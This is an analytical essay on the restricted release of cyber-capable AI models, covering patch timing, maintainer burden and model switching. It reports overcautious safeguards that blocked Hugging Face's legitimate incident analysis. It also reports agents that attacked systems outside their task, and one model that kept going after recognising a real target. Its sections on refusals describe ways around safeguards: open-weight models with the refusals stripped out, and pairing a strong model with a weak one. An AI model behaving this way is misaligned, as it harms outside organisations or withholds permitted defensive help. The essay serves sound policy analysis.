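A model that can break into computers can also help people find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Selected partners now use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers get models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September with similar restrictions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use the model's full cyber abilities.

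People outside these programmes can benefit from them. If Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, everyone who installs the update is safer. But if a bank uses the model to fix its own website, criminals may turn to another bank, much as Mexican car thieves turned to states where the same cars had no trackers.

A fix to shared software can also put some users at greater risk. Attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program with a hidden flaw, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in through it this year. After the maker publishes a fix, 9,000 companies install it at once and avoid 90 break-ins. The other 1,000 can't update quickly, perhaps because they run hospital equipment that needs recertifying after every change. If their risk rises to 5%, they suffer 50 break-ins instead of 10. Total break-ins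 fall from 100 to 50, but the fix adds 0.44 break-ins for each one it prevents.

The head start ends when attackers get a model that is about as good. They may get one by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify, even to remove its refusals. In December 2025, AISI estimated that these models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate was for general ability, so the gap for cyber attacks could be longer or shorter, and the gap may have changed since.

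If attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders get theirs, defenders have little time to spare. They might need a month to find and confirm a flaw. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which leaves about two months for users to install the update. If the gap is four months, attackers could have a comparable model by the time the fix comes out.

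When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The refusals did limited harm, partly because an open model was available. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

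Admitting more defenders would help in such cases, but each partner that runs a model without safeguards is one more place from which the model's agents could reach other people's computers. The incidents that Anthropic and AISI reported all involved organisations with a legitimate reason to use such a model. Anthropic says it is writing security practices for its Mythos 5 partners similar to those for its outside testers.

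### The people who have to fix the bugs

Much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers maintain. A company with a powerful model can easily find flaws in this code, but somebody has to read each report, check that the problem is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. When Anthropic announced its programme in April, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

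At first, the main problem was false reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool used in billions of devices. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports the project received were AI-written nonsense. Only about 5% of that year's reports described real vulnerabilities. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

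Better AI models have replaced some of the bogus bug reports with real ones, which are more useful but take more work. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, said in spring 2026 that the Linux security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said that most were now correct and that the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. If each report takes two hours, seven a day would occupy nearly two people full-time.

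The extra work burdens volunteers, and it becomes a safety risk if a tired maintainer overlooks a serious flaw among many minor ones or gives up the project. A deadline for making flaws public makes this worse, because attackers can then learn about flaws that nobody has had time to fix. Late in 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used video program, complained that Google's AI had found a bug in their code for playing videos from a 1995 computer game and that Google expected them to fix it.

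Finders can take on part of this burden by checking reports before sending them, including a tested fix, and paying maintainers for their time. Anthropic said in April that people would check its reports before sending them, and it offered $4 million to open-source security groups. Reporting the most dangerous flaws first and letting maintainers set the pace would also help, although less dangerous flaws would then stay open longer.

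### When one model refuses

There is little evidence on how often people turn to another model after one refuses to help them. Each company can see its own users, but it can rarely see what they do after it turns them away.

The best-documented case of switching models involves a defender, Hugging Face, which switched to GLM-5.2. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that criminal chatbots sold as WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model. This shows that criminals use models whose safeguards they can get around, but not that they had tried a stricter model first.

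An experiment suggests that some people whose requests are refused by one model may not need to switch completely to another. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt combined a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that was easier to misuse. The strong model did the difficult, harmless-looking parts of a task and the weak model did the rest. When the task was to write code with a hidden weakness, the combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than 3% of the time. The experiment did not measure how often criminals combine models this way.

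Suppose a developer's model refuses to help 1,000 people commit fraud. If 600 give up and 400 switch to a model that is half as useful to them, the refusals prevent 80% of the harm. If all 1,000 switch to an equally useful model, the refusals prevent none of it.

In both cases the victims are mostly people the criminals would have defrauded anyway. The switch therefore reduces b, the harm the safeguard prevents, and leaves e close to zero. A burglar who moves from a house with bars to the house next door, by contrast, harms someone new. The refusal harms others only if the new model leads criminals to different victims, or if the refusal blocks someone like Hugging Face who is trying to protect other people.

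Companies could better measure whether misuse of other models rises after one developer tightens its rules by sharing information about banned accounts, with personal details removed. They still couldn't track misuse of open-weight models that people run privately.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers rely too much on making the model refuse requests. Whether an answer is harmful usually depends on who wants it and what they do with it, which is information the model lacks. A request for an email that asks customers to click on a link looks the same whether the link leads to a shop or to a site that steals passwords. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences elsewhere,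 such as in the email system that scans the link.

Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models supports them, since an attacker and an investigator may paste in exactly the same commands. OpenAI's follow-up experiments do too. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its coding customers use, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that the same model can be dangerous in one setting and much less so in another.

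The argument is weaker for agents that act on their own. The person writing an email decides where the link goes, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The model's own behaviour is then one of the defences, because a model that stops by itself protects outsiders even when its developer has made a mistake with the network. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped, though Anthropic warns that these weren't controlled comparisons.

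Defences outside the model also take time to build, and small organisations often can't afford them. A model's refusal can protect people who have never heard of the model. Developers therefore still have reason to make models behave better, even though Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to doubt any claim that a model is safe wherever people use it.

### Assessing restricted release

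Suppose a developer gives a model with strong cyber abilities to 100 selected organisations for six months. The table compares this with the developer keeping the model to itself. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Break-ins without the programme | Break-ins with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected organisations | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Users of their software who update quickly | 900 | 700 | −200 |
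| Users of their software who update late | 300 | 360 | +60 |
| Organisations whose software nobody checks | 500 | 520 | +20 |
| Total | 1,740 | 1,605 | −135 |

The programme protects the first two groups, so b is 215. It exposes the other two, so e is 80 and the ratio is 0.37. But the developer may also have meant to protect the late updaters. If so, their 60 extra break-ins reduce b to 155, e is 20 and the ratio is 0.13. The total is the same either way, but the lower ratio makes it easier to overlook the late updaters.

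A fix removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, but the attacker can still look for another victim. In this respect the programme is more like a car immobiliser than a hidden tracker, which helps the police arrest thieves. It is likely to divert some attacks to other victims until most of the easy targets have gone. The developer could divert fewer attacks by choosing partners whose software many other people use and helping those people update. It could also reserve some places in the programme for hospitals, local governments and others that run old or unusual systems.

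How long the programme's head start lasts depends on rivals. A competitor trying to win customers might release a similar model to everyone, which would end the head start early. Or it might copy the restriction, as OpenAI has in effect done with Astra, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

If every closed developer imposed the same restrictions, attackers would have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, or steal access. But defenders outside the programmes would meet refusals everywhere, as Hugging Face did, and would depend on open models. Volunteers might get the same bug report from several companies. If all the developers chose the same large partners, the organisations in the last row of the table would gain little however many programmes there were. The developers could deal with much of this by sharing one list of reported flaws and one application process for defenders.

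To estimate the real ratio, researchers would need to know when each organisation joined, when each fix came out, how quickly users installed it, and how many break-ins each group suffered. If the programme admitted equally suitable applicants in random order, researchers could measure the benefit to members by comparing those who had joined with those still waiting. This would be better than comparing members with outsiders, because developers probably choose organisations that already have good security. It would also be better than comparing break-ins before and after the programme, because attackers' own tools are improving. To measure the harm to outsiders, researchers would have to compare industries or regions where many organisations had joined with similar ones where few had.

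Even then they could miss a small effect. Chance alone would make the 500 break-ins in the last group vary by about 22, so nobody could be confident that the programme caused the 20 extra ones. But the ratio wouldn't reach 1 until that group suffered 155 extra break-ins, a rise of 31%, which would be much easier to detect. Good records could therefore show whether the programme did more harm than good, even if they couldn't rule out some harm.

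Such records don't exist yet, partly because victims can't report what they haven't noticed. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.
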